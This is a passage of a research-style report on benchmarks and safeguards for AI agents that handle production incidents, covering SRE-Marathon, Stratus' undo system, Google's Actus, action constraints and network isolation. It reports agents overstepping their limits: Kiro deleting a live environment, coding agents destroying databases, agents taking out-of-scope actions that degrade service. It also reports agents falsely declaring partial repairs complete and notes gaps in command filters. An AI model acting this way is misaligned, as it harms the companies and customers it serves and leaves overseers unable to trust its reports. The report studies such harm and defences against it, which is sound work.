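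In Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the affected program. It first made two configuration changes that had no effect, then tried a change to the deployment that the benchmark's policy checks rejected. It reached the rollback at minute 52, two minutes before the fault was due to be removed. The program did not recover in time, and Claude Code received no credit for the repair.

A real fault would not have disappeared at minute 54, so the late rollback might have ended the incident a few minutes later. That repair would have been slow and left two useless changes for someone to clean up, but it would still have fixed the fault, and SRE-Marathon counts it the same as no repair.

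### When the harm measures disagree

No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but this is weak evidence of restraint. The three forbidden operations are reading a secret, deleting a namespace and editing the benchmark's own rules. None is among the 19 tools, so an agent would have had to request an operation it had not been offered. Agents with a full command line, by contrast, can delete a namespace as easily as they can restart a pod.

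All of the intervention risk in these results therefore comes from out-of-scope actions. It was highest for ReAct, at 21.7% of actions with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. However, customers fared about as well with ReAct and GPT-5.6 Luna as with no agent, with degradation at 100.8%. RAG with Kimi K2.5 had one of the lowest risks, 1.5%, but the worst degradation of all, 150.5%.

The two measures can differ because an action within the incident's scope can still be a bad one. A rollback may remove a working version, and a restart may interrupt a program that was still working. A late rollback could also bring a fault back, because the rollback tool restores a program's previous version, which may be the defective one if the test software has already removed it. The researchers do not report whether this happened, but about 47% of RAG's 68 actions touched no service with a live fault.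 Only about one of the 68 can have been out of scope, since the scope of an incident includes services that the fault merely affects.

The difference between RAG and Keep-agent is harder to explain. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent took 69 actions, 46% of them on services without a live fault, and its risk was 0.014. RAG's figures were almost identical, but its degradation level was 150.5%, compared with 92.1% for Keep-agent. Either the two methods chose actions that differed in some way the risk measure doesn't capture, or the degradation level varies a lot from run to run.

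Some evidence supports the second explanation. ORBIT changed nothing, so its degradation level should have been 100%. It was 92.8% with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna, which suggests differences of several points can arise by chance. OpsMem carried out only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5 and ended at 124.3%. Five bad actions could explain that level, but so could chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpsMem had the lowest level of all, 77.4%, without a single credited repair. The researchers compare every run with only one recording per release of what happens when no agent acts, so an unusual recording would distort many of the results.

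Of the 19 combinations, 7 had a degradation level above 100%. A result slightly over 100% means little, and each figure averages only three runs. But four combinations were above 120%, and ORBIT's results give no reason to expect chance variation that large. At least some of these agents probably made the service worse.

The main score, the Marathon-Score, does not reflect degradation. Runbook came second despite a degradation level of 111%, while OpsMem had the lowest degradation but scored only about half of Keep-agent's best. A company that chose its agent by this score would mostly be choosing the one that sorts alerts best.

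A system with a lower risk can still take more out-of-scope actions if it acts more often. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 had a risk of 0.200 over five actions, which could be a single out-of-scope action. Runbook's risk was 0.028, but over 179 actions that is about five. A company would want to know the risk, the number of actions and what each action did, because restarting an unaffected program and shutting it down count equally towards the risk.

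### The same agent with fewer faults

The researchers also tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter runs with five or ten faults. The software introduced one fault at each call and did not remove any until the run ended, so ReAct had the rest of the run to repair each one.

| Faults in the run | Runs | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Marathon-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
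| 5 | 6 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 3 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

ReAct repaired half the faults in the five-fault runs. In the long runs it repaired almost none, although it correlated alerts nearly as well. Its Marathon-Score fell by only about a third because correlation counts for so much of the score.

In the five-fault runs, ReAct repaired 15 of the 30 faults but located only six, so at least nine repairs did not follow a correct diagnosis. Repairs without a correct diagnosis also occurred in SREGym, but the Marathon-Score gives such repairs no credit.

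Overlapping faults probably contribute to the fall in repairs, but the short and long runs also differ in how long faults last, how often the software calls the agent, which faults it injects and which machines it uses. The researchers therefore call the contrast qualitative. The difference in how long faults last could alone explain much of the fall, since an agent that needs 15 minutes can succeed in a short run but almost never in a long one. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping fault lifetimes fixed and varying only the number of faults.

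The drop between five and ten faults is better evidence, because in both cases the faults stay until the end of the run. But a fault introduced near the end leaves little time for repair. In the ten-fault runs, the most common outcome, for 56% of faults, was that the agent acted on the right service but did not repair it.

The comparison covers only success, so it leaves open whether an agent under less pressure also does less harm.

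### How far the results carry

The most serious limit is how long the faults last. With Kimi K2.5, methods that correlated many faults typically took two and a half to three minutes to report one. In the successful Online Boutique case, recovery took up to five minutes after the correct rollback. An agent that matched both times would need about eight minutes, longer than many of the faults last. For comparison, Clark and colleagues report average mitigation times of about 6 to 22 minutes on single incidents in SREGym.

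A perfect agent might therefore score well below 100, and nobody has measured how far below. The researchers could find out by applying the correct repair to each fault as soon as its first alert appears. But short lifetimes can't explain all the failures, because agents often chose the wrong remedy or didn't act.

The pace is also much faster than companies expect of people. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, an incident takes an average of six hours to deal with, including the written review and any bug fixes, so an engineer should face at most two in a 12-hour shift. SRE-Marathon has thirty times as many faults in about an eighth of the time. This makes the benchmark closer to a stress test than to an ordinary shift, although agents work faster than people and don't have to write a review here, and real failures sometimes happen together.

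SRE-Marathon tested cheap models. The researchers allowed less than $8 per run, or about 13 cents per fault, and the most expensive combination averaged $4.45. They argue that teams with large volumes of alerts need affordable models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, low-cost member of a series whose flagship is Sol. Kimi K2.5 had an end-to-end success rate of about 27% on SREGym's single incidents, so it was a weak choice even without overlapping faults. The results are therefore poor evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 could do with a larger budget.

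Stronger models also struggle with several faults at once, though much less. Fu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, on tasks with one to three faults. The models passed 47.8% of runs with a single cause and 31.4% of those with more than one. They warn against attributing this gap to the extra faults, because the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. In a third of the runs with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair but nearly always declared the work complete. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $3.28 each, most of the cost of an SRE-Marathon run with sixty faults.

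Finally, the results depend on which faults the software draws. All ten methods faced the same schedule on each application, which makes the comparison between them fairer but doesn't show how they would perform on another. The researchers ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on two further schedules in Astronomy Shop. It scored 20.1 on the shared schedule and 7.3 and 17.0 on the others, with intervention risks of 0.136, 0.593 and 0.250. On the schedule where it scored 7.3, more than half of its actions were out of scope, a far higher share than any in the main results. Keep-agent's lead of about eight points over Runbook could shrink or disappear with different faults. The low repair rate is less likely to change, since ReAct repaired no more than 5.1% of faults on any of the three schedules.

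## Do undo, policy checks and isolation prevent harm?

A company can put several safeguards around a model. It can withhold certain tools (SRE-Marathon's agents had none for deleting a network policy), reverse changes that go wrong, check each action before it runs, or isolate parts of a system so that damage doesn't spread. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, but they have mostly measured whether repairs succeed and seldom measured how much harm the safeguards prevent.

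### How Stratus reverses a repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe the agent that Clark and colleagues later tested in SREGym. Stratus consists of four agents, and a fixed program decides which of them runs next:

- The detection agent looks for signs of failure and can only read.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause, and it too can only read.
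- The mitigation agent plans a repair and runs the commands.
- The undo agent reverses those commands if the repair fails.

Stratus records each change on a stack, along with the changed object's earlier state. The undo agent reverses the latest change first. The order matters when the mitigation agent has patched the same program twice, because undoing the first patch and then the second would leave the program with the settings it had between the two. Kubernetes makes undoing changes fairly easy, because once Stratus restores an object's old description, Kubernetes adjusts the cluster to match it.

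After each attempt, Stratus checks whether the alert has cleared, whether user requests succeed, and whether pods and storage are healthy. If any check fails, the undo agent returns the system to its state before the attempt. The mitigation agent then tries again, up to nine times, with notes on what went wrong.

### Transactional no-regression

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that an agent cannot leave a system worse than it found it. They first define the severity of a system state s as

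μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and L is the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and μ is infinite if the whole system is down.

The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are sequences of at most K commands (20 in Stratus). If a transaction starts in state s_pre and ends in state s_post, then

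- Stratus keeps the changes if μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre);
- otherwise it undoes them and returns to s_pre.

Let b be the severity when Stratus detected the failure. Transactional no-regression is the property that

μ(s) ≤ b for every state s outside a transaction

Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores s_pre exactly, and that no transaction exceeds K commands. The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b, and reading telemetry does not change it. Stratus keeps a transaction only if it has not raised severity, and undoing one restores s_pre. Severity therefore never exceeds b after any step. The proof does not use the limit of K commands.

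The proof also holds only if nothing else changes the severity, which is unrealistic for a live service. Suppose severity is 15 and a correct repair would lower it to 9, but an unrelated crash during the repair adds 8. The final severity is 17, so the rule would undo the correct repair.

The property also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent shuts down a program, patches it and starts three copies, and severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. The other agents see only the 15 and the 11, but customers also experience the 22.

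### A change that Stratus reversed

Chen and colleagues publish a record of one repair from *AIOpsLab*. The hotel booking application had lost its storage classes, the objects that tell Kubernetes how to create disks, so six databases could not start. The mitigation agent created a storage class for one database but named the wrong provisioner, the program that makes the disks, so that database still could not start.

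Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the provisioner of an existing storage class, so the faulty class would have blocked a corrected one with the same name. The undo agent deleted the faulty class before the next attempt, and Stratus solved the problem after 152 steps.

Under the formal rule, the useless storage class could probably have stayed, since it made nothing worse. Stratus removed it because it undoes every attempt that fails its checks. This is stricter than the rule requires, and it was useful here.

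However, undo did not make the agent careful. On its next attempt, the agent restarted Consul, which the other programs use to find one another, even though it had already confirmed that Consul was running and correctly configured. Undo cannot recover requests that such a restart interrupts.

### A deletion that nobody can reverse

Suppose a database won't start because its files are damaged, and the agent deletes and recreates its storage claim, the object that connects the database to its disk. If the storage class has the reclaim policy "Delete", as in the previous case, Kubernetes erases the disk along with the claim. An undo could restore the old claim's description, but Kubernetes would attach a new, empty disk. The guarantee no longer holds because it assumes that undo is exact.

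Stratus might not even attempt the undo. The database can start with an empty disk, and then the alerts clear and severity falls, so the rule keeps the change. The rule would also keep the deletion of every network policy in the blocked-frontend example, because the formula doesn't count lost protection.

Stratus guards against irreversible actions by refusing them or replacing them with reversible ones. For example, its tools turn a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. This works only if Stratus detects that the action is destructive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions. The only destructive command in their published list is deleting a namespace.

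Undo is harder still when an action affects something outside the cluster. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing payments or deletions is rarer than reversing internal changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent retrying a request after a restore may write a slightly different version of it, which the receiving server treats as new. An agent that issued refunds during an incident could therefore issue them twice.

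### Does undo help?

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus in 2025 on 13 mitigation problems from *AIOpsLab* and 18 from ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of the *AIOpsLab* problems, compared with 46.2% for the benchmark's own agent using the same model, and 50.0% of the ITBench problems, compared with 9.2%. Stratus took more than three times as long as the *AIOpsLab* agent and cost about four times as much ($0.88 per problem). They then removed parts of Stratus to see which mattered.

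| Version of Stratus | *AIOpsLab* | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 50.0% (9 of 18) |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 50.0% (9 of 18) |
| One attempt | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 11.1% (2 of 18) |

On *AIOpsLab*, retrying helped Stratus little unless it first cleaned up after the failed attempt. It solved 69.2% of problems with undo and 23.1% without, a difference of only six problems. The 69.2% was also its best result across five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the other four settings, it solved between 33.3% and 56.4%. These results are all above 23.1%, so undo probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

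On ITBench, undo made no difference, partly because restarting pods is enough to solve eight of the problems. The fault injector does not recognise the replacement pods, so it does not affect them. Many of the agent's mistakes, such as naming a software image that doesn't exist, were easy to correct on the next attempt.

These experiments measured successful repairs, not harm. Chen and colleagues point out that without undo, side effects that set off no alert could build up on ITBench, but they did not count these side effects. Stratus also keeps every change made by a successful attempt, so undo does not remove that attempt's side effects.

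Stratus had the highest mitigation rate in SREGym (78.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no noise). Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for this, but they did not test Stratus without it. Claude Code, which used the same model without Stratus' undo agent, repaired only eight fewer systems in 270 runs, so undo-and-retry may matter less with a stronger model.

With noise, Stratus' rate fell to 61.1% and it often ran out of time. Its checks may help explain the timeouts, because an unrelated pod crash can make a good repair look like a failure and trigger another round of undo and retry. Clark and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but comparing severity before and after a repair cannot separate the agent's effects from other changes in the system.

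### Checks before an action runs

Google's AI Operator, the agent that selects mitigations, cannot change production systems directly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a separate system called Actus that receives its requests and handles them in stages:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of permitted tools, such as adding capacity or moving traffic away from a group of machines, and turns the agent's request into a specific plan.
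2. It runs the plan as a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress.
3. If the risk is unusually high, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the plan.
4. After the action, it monitors whether the mitigation worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

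The risk assessment depends on circumstances. Moving traffic away from some machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak time, when the remaining machines have no spare capacity. Google also gives agents their own identities with limited permissions, so an agent doesn't inherit all of its developer's permissions.

These checks might not stop an agent from deleting all the shop's network policies. The incident is open, and the dry run would correctly list three deletions. The outcome would depend on whether the risk assessment counts lost protection. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list ongoing deployments, the service's remaining allowance for errors, active incidents and the time of day as factors, but not lost protection.

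The white paper doesn't report how many actions Actus blocked or how many permitted actions did harm. The benefits it measures are in speed. For example, a tool that suggests likely causes to engineers shortened the time to mitigation by 10%. So although the paper is good evidence of how Google designed its safeguards, it provides only weak evidence of how well they work.

Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, measured harm with and without a similar layer. The agents, which use GPT-4, can propose only seven types of action, including restarting a program, changing the number of copies and limiting traffic. Each type has a declared way to recover if something goes wrong:

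- A restartable action is safe to repeat.
- A reversible action has an exact opposite, such as removing the copies that it added.
- A compensatable action needs a planned follow-up, such as restoring traffic after diverting it.

Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, are not among the seven, and an operator would have to authorise one separately. A small trusted program checks every plan against these rules and a list of the services involved in the incident.

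In tests on running applications, unconstrained agents caused harm in 90% of cases and constrained agents in none. In simulation, the constraints reduced the rate from 77% to 4%. These results are the clearest evidence that limiting actions can prevent harm. However, Bindschaedler's stated goal is to avoid "sustained degradation", which doesn't cover the loss of a network policy because that loss causes no degradation. The safeguard also rules out repairs that require deleting a network policy, since none of the seven permitted actions can do this.

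A stricter rule can have the same drawback. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for Kubernetes that forbids agents to delete anything in production. This would protect the database's disk but also prevent the narrowest repair of the blocked frontend, which requires a deletion. The agent could still propose that deletion for a person to review, or ask for approval to add a policy that lets the frontend's traffic through.

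Command filters can also miss commands they are meant to block. Stratus' published rules block commands that read a configuration from standard input, yet the agent created its faulty storage class with such a command. The filter may have allowed it because the agent supplied the configuration in the same command. No harm resulted, but a filter for dangerous commands could have similar gaps.

### Isolation in ANI-Gamut

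Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, tested agents that configure a computer network shared by many customers, or tenants. The test network has about 25 nodes and already carries many services when the agent arrives, so a careless change could break somebody else's connection. They gave agents the same tasks through four interfaces:

- a raw command shell with no restrictions;
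- a bounded interface that accepts only configuration commands and can restore a snapshot;
- the bounded interface with a blocklist of destructive commands;
- a typed interface, in which the agent requests a service and ordinary software makes the changes, checks them and rolls them back if they fail.

Each existing service has conditions that must remain true, and it counts as damaged if any of them fails after the agent acts. A run is damage-free only if no existing service is damaged. Bracciale and colleagues also label each run as a clean success, a dangerous success, a clean failure or a destructive failure. SREGym has no equivalent of "dangerous success".

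The interface had a large effect on success. One task was to add two sites to a customer's network, move two and remove one. Agents with the raw shell failed all six runs, while those with the typed interface completed all six using about a ninth of the tokens. In a simpler task with 20 runs per interface, agents succeeded in 4 runs with the shell, 7 with the bounded interface and 11 with the blocklist added.

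No agent damaged another tenant's service in any of the 88 runs, whichever interface it used. The blocklist never had to stop a command. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the lack of damage mainly to the network keeping each tenant's routes in a separate table, so that even overlapping addresses cannot interfere. They add that struggling agents gave up without disturbing other tenants.

Agents giving up can't fully explain the lack of damage, because 35 runs succeeded and did no damage either. But Bracciale and colleagues never ran the tasks without isolation, so they have not shown how much damage it prevented. The tasks may have offered few opportunities for harm. The researchers expect isolation to fail where tenants share something, such as a firewall with one set of rules that a careless command could erase.

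The number of runs also limits the conclusion. When an event never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, which is 15% for 20 runs and 3.4% for all 88. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that network operators need a damage rate near one in 100,000. Showing that an agent meets that rate would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

Isolation also stops working if the agent removes it. In the blocked-frontend example, network policies isolate the Redis store and the payment service, so an agent that deletes those policies removes the safeguard. A company could prevent this by letting the agent change the frontend's policies but not the others. It would have to set this up carefully, because Kubernetes' ordinary permissions cover either whole types of object or objects with particular names.

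### The model or the system around it?

A benchmark that runs with safeguards switched on measures the model and the safeguards together. That is what a company wants to know about a product it plans to use, but it says little about how the same model would behave elsewhere. Let a be the share of runs in which the model attempts something harmful, and c the share of those runs in which the safeguards prevent the harm. Then

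harm rate = a × (1 − c)

Suppose model A attempts harm in 20% of runs, but its safeguards stop 95% of those attempts, so its harm rate is 1%. Model B attempts harm in 2% of runs and has no safeguards, so its harm rate is 2%. A test of the complete systems would favour A, although B's harm rate would be 0.1% with equally effective safeguards.

Benchmarks should therefore report how often the model does harm on a disposable testbed without safeguards and how often harm still occurs with safeguards in place. Recording blocked attempts, as SRE-Marathon does for forbidden operations, takes less effort but can't replace the runs without safeguards, because being blocked may change what the agent does next. In Bindschaedler's system, for example, the software gives the planner its reason for rejecting a plan, and the planner has up to three attempts to produce an acceptable one.

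It helps if developers can replace the model without changing the safeguards. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a Kubernetes repair system in which either a language model or an ordinary program can propose an action, and the same fixed checks decide whether it runs. Researchers could use such a system to compare models behind identical checks, and then change the checks while keeping the model. They should also count the correct repairs that the checks reject, since a system that blocked every action would prevent harm but also prevent every repair.

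Few of the published experiments make even one of these comparisons.

| Safeguard | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Undo in Stratus, on *AIOpsLab* | 9 of 13 problems solved; harm not counted | 3 of 13 solved; harm not counted |
| Bindschaedler's limited actions, on running applications | Harm in 0% of cases | Harm in 90% of cases |
| Google's Actus | No harm figures published | No harm figures published |
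| Blocklist in ANI-Gamut | No damage in 24 runs | No damage in 24 runs |
| Separate routing tables in ANI-Gamut | No damage in 88 runs | Not tested |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could repeat the Stratus experiment and compare the cluster before and after each successful repair to see whether undo reduces side effects as well as failures. They could also rerun the ANI-Gamut tasks with several tenants in one routing table.

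## What do the scores say about agents in production?

The highest scores on these benchmarks come from small applications that researchers broke on purpose. Companies run larger and older systems, which can fail in ways nobody has written down. Most companies that publicly describe their agents let them investigate freely but restrict what they can change.

### Faults that nobody injected

*DataTrace* compares injected faults with faults that arose in real work. It covers data pipelines, which are programs that move and transform data, so its results may not hold for online services. Three models looked for the cause of each fault, and the table shows how often their first answer was right.

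| Model | Injected faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The models rank the same way on injected and natural faults, so injected faults may be good enough to identify the stronger model. However, two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and there were only ten natural incidents. The scores themselves differed between the two sets. GPT-5 did much better on the natural faults, so injected faults are not always easier.

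The two sets also contained different kinds of fault. The researchers measured this with total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of each set that belong to fault family x. TV is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no family in common, and it was 1 for these two sets. Nearly all the natural incidents came from logic errors that gave no explicit sign of failure, so practice on crashed pods and wrong port numbers prepares an agent poorly for them.

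Injected faults can also be unrealistically close together in time. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined 70 cases from OpenRCA's Market system. Each case covers 30 minutes of telemetry, but the median gap between injected faults was 26.6 minutes, and 26 of the cases contain a second fault. An agent could find a genuine fault in one of these cases and still be marked wrong, whereas an on-call engineer would want to hear about both faults.

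Some answer keys name causes that would not occur in production. According to *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026), the correct answer in ITBench's Chaos Mesh snapshots is the injected Chaos Mesh object. The researchers therefore hid the injector in twelve scenarios and accepted the affected service as the answer. Their system identified the service in eight of them. An answer that names the Chaos Mesh object could be correct in ITBench but lose marks in ITBench-AA, which penalizes naming the injection software.

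A real incident may also turn out to be about something other than a fault. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie describes a New Year's Eve when requests to one of the company's models began to fail. Claude traced the failures to an unhandled error in the image-processing code. It kept querying and found about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that the errors were a sign of fraud. Palcuie would have reported the bug and stopped there. In a benchmark task with only the bug in the answer key, the oracle might have penalised the fraud finding as a mistaken extra cause.

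Claude did much worse on a failure that recurs in Anthropic's own service. The servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't reprocess the whole text for every word they generate. If they lose the cache, they must process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions fixes this case, but Palcuie expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in others.

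SREGym's retry storm is the closest test of this mistake, because the extra traffic there is also a result of the failure. Models have improved since Palcuie's talk, but when Rachleff and colleagues launched Devin Oncall in October, they were still using a second agent to look for this mistake, among others.

### Old systems and missing context

In most benchmarks, the agent can find everything it needs in the telemetry, configuration or code. Palcuie points out that Claude doesn't know the history of a ten-year-old system, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. Sometimes the engineers don't know either. In *The more an AI can break, the less you let it do*, Van Onselen describes joining a team that had inherited a search cache none of them understood. It had failed only once in the year they had owned it, so there were hardly any past incidents to learn from.

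Real systems also produce far more data. NeuBird, which sells an incident-response agent, says some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). Rachleff and colleagues accept that SREGym-Lite shows what models can do in "contained systems", and say legacy systems and huge volumes of telemetry are the harder part of production work.

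Companies can give agents some of the missing knowledge, but most benchmarks don't allow for this. *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, argues that ordinary coding agents can already investigate a cluster. Good notes might help such an agent, but they can also mislead it, as records of past investigations seem to have done in Wang and colleagues' Train Ticket tests. Nobody has published a test that compares how agents do on the same incidents with current notes, outdated notes and no notes.

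### What agents may change today

*AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of 2026 conference slides by Budichenko, reports that 62% of organisations have started adopting AI for this work. The figure does not show whether their agents can act or only read, which matters more for safety than whether an organisation has adopted AI.

Amazon's Kiro team runs the service behind Kiro, the company's coding agent, and uses the agent to investigate that service's alarms. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent reported 13 minutes and 35 seconds later that a model's responses were stalling because of either a software bug or a capacity problem. The on-call engineer then only had to choose between escalating the problem and fixing the bug. The diagnosis was useful to the engineer even though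 an exact-match oracle would reject it for leaving two causes open.

The agent has read-only access to the team's Amazon cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read. The rest take other actions, such as posting to the ticket. The read-only access is better evidence of caution than the percentage, because a single bad change can cause an outage. The agent also has 107 written playbooks. It first sees only an index, then opens the playbook that matches the alarm.

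Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the systems that build and test the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It most often proposes a fix as a code change, which a person reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent can raise or lower the share of traffic that reaches new code without asking a person first. These changes are narrow and easy to reverse, but the agent works with an engineer's own permissions, whereas Google's agents have their own identities with limited permissions.

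Cognition describes customers who let its agent, Devin, do more. It says that Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, from start to finish. At Reducto, Devin often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a code change before paging an engineer. At a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, engineers review its analysis. Cognition also says that Devin Oncall handles thousands of production alerts a day. These are a vendor's claims about selected customers, and the incidents counted as "handled" could include fixes that somebody later had to undo.

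Other vendors mostly advertise speed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says early users of its DevOps Agent reported repair times up to 75% lower, which is the best case. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's assistant found a root cause 3.5 times faster, but in a single incident. NeuBird says its agent can build a security patch and help roll it out, with the customer's approval, in "milliseconds to seconds". This is hard to believe, since building and deploying a program often takes minutes.

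Users' own impressions of time saved are unreliable too. John Allspaw, who advises companies on incidents, makes this point in a discussion published in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026). He cites a 2025 study by METR, an AI research organisation, in which developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The study concerned programming with older tools, so it doesn't show that today's agents slow down incident response, but it does show why a company should time its incidents rather than ask its engineers how much time they saved.

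### Outages involving AI agents

An AI tool can contribute to an outage by writing faulty code that people later deploy, by giving an engineer bad advice, or by changing a live system itself. Remediation benchmarks test only the last of these, and press coverage often fails to distinguish between the three.

The best-known case of an agent changing a live system happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, describes a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system. Engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

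Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the cause. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions made the deletion possible, but if the report is right, it happened because the agent chose to do it. A benchmark that recorded side effects could measure how often agents make such choices. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon agent, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

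Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week around the start of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of AI's role. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

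The deleted reference suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider problem, but an early draft can be wrong. If Amazon's account is correct, a person changed the shopping site on an agent's advice, so restricting the agent to read-only access would not have prevented the incident.

Reports also differ on Amazon's response. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers need two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Both can be true if the reviews apply to all changes, whether or not they are AI-assisted.

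Coding agents have also destroyed databases. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. SABER tests for much the same error in tasks where the project contains a warning, and models had their highest violation rate on those tasks.

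*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. The count doesn't show how common such damage is, because nobody knows how many times agents acted without causing any. People make these mistakes too. An overly broad removal command started the 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service (Tianpan.co, 2026). A fair comparison would need the rate of damage per change for agents and for engineers doing similar work, and no company has published both.

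### Should agents be read-only during incidents?

Beth Adele Long, who works with Allspaw at Adaptive Capacity Labs, argues in Salter's article that agents should have read-only access during incidents. Long says any permission to make changes that is "powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous", and that responders are already confused without having to untangle a strange decision made at machine speed. Long considered an exception for trivial, low-risk situations but decided against it.

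SRE-Marathon offers some support for this position, since a few of its agents probably made the service worse. However, those agents used cheap models and worked under unusually demanding conditions. A count of the side effects of successful repairs would be more relevant, but SREGym doesn't provide one.

Read-only access also has drawbacks. Long finds that checking an agent's "wall of text" during an incident takes more effort than judging a colleague's short statement, because people know which colleagues to trust. A wrong diagnosis can also mislead an engineer. Palcuie warns that a new team member would immediately believe Claude's theory about capacity. The benchmarks test agents alone, so they cannot show whether an agent's diagnosis helps engineers. ARFBench's combined score for a person and a model was hypothetical.

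The case for letting agents act is that they could fix incidents faster and let engineers sleep. Palcuie calls on-call work a tax on people, and hopes that models will eventually take over standard mitigations such as rollbacks so that engineers can work on prevention. A read-only agent can shorten a night call, but somebody still has to wake up. Reducto's technology chief says in Cognition's announcement that Reducto's engineers mostly don't get paged any more.

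SREGym-Lite's perfect scores are the strongest benchmark evidence for this side, since the agents repaired every system as well as diagnosing it. Whether that is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that acting alone saves t minutes of outage when the agent is right and adds h minutes when it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, acting alone shortens outages on average when

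p × t > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (t + h)

The examples below are invented and assume that waiting for a person takes 15 minutes. The last example uses the reported length of the Cost Explorer outage.

| If the agent is wrong | Added outage | How often it must be right |
|---|---|---|
| A rollback changes nothing and wastes 5 minutes | 5 minutes | More than 25% |
| A restart takes a healthy database offline | 60 minutes | More than 80% |
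| A deletion takes 13 hours to repair | 780 minutes | More than 98.1% |

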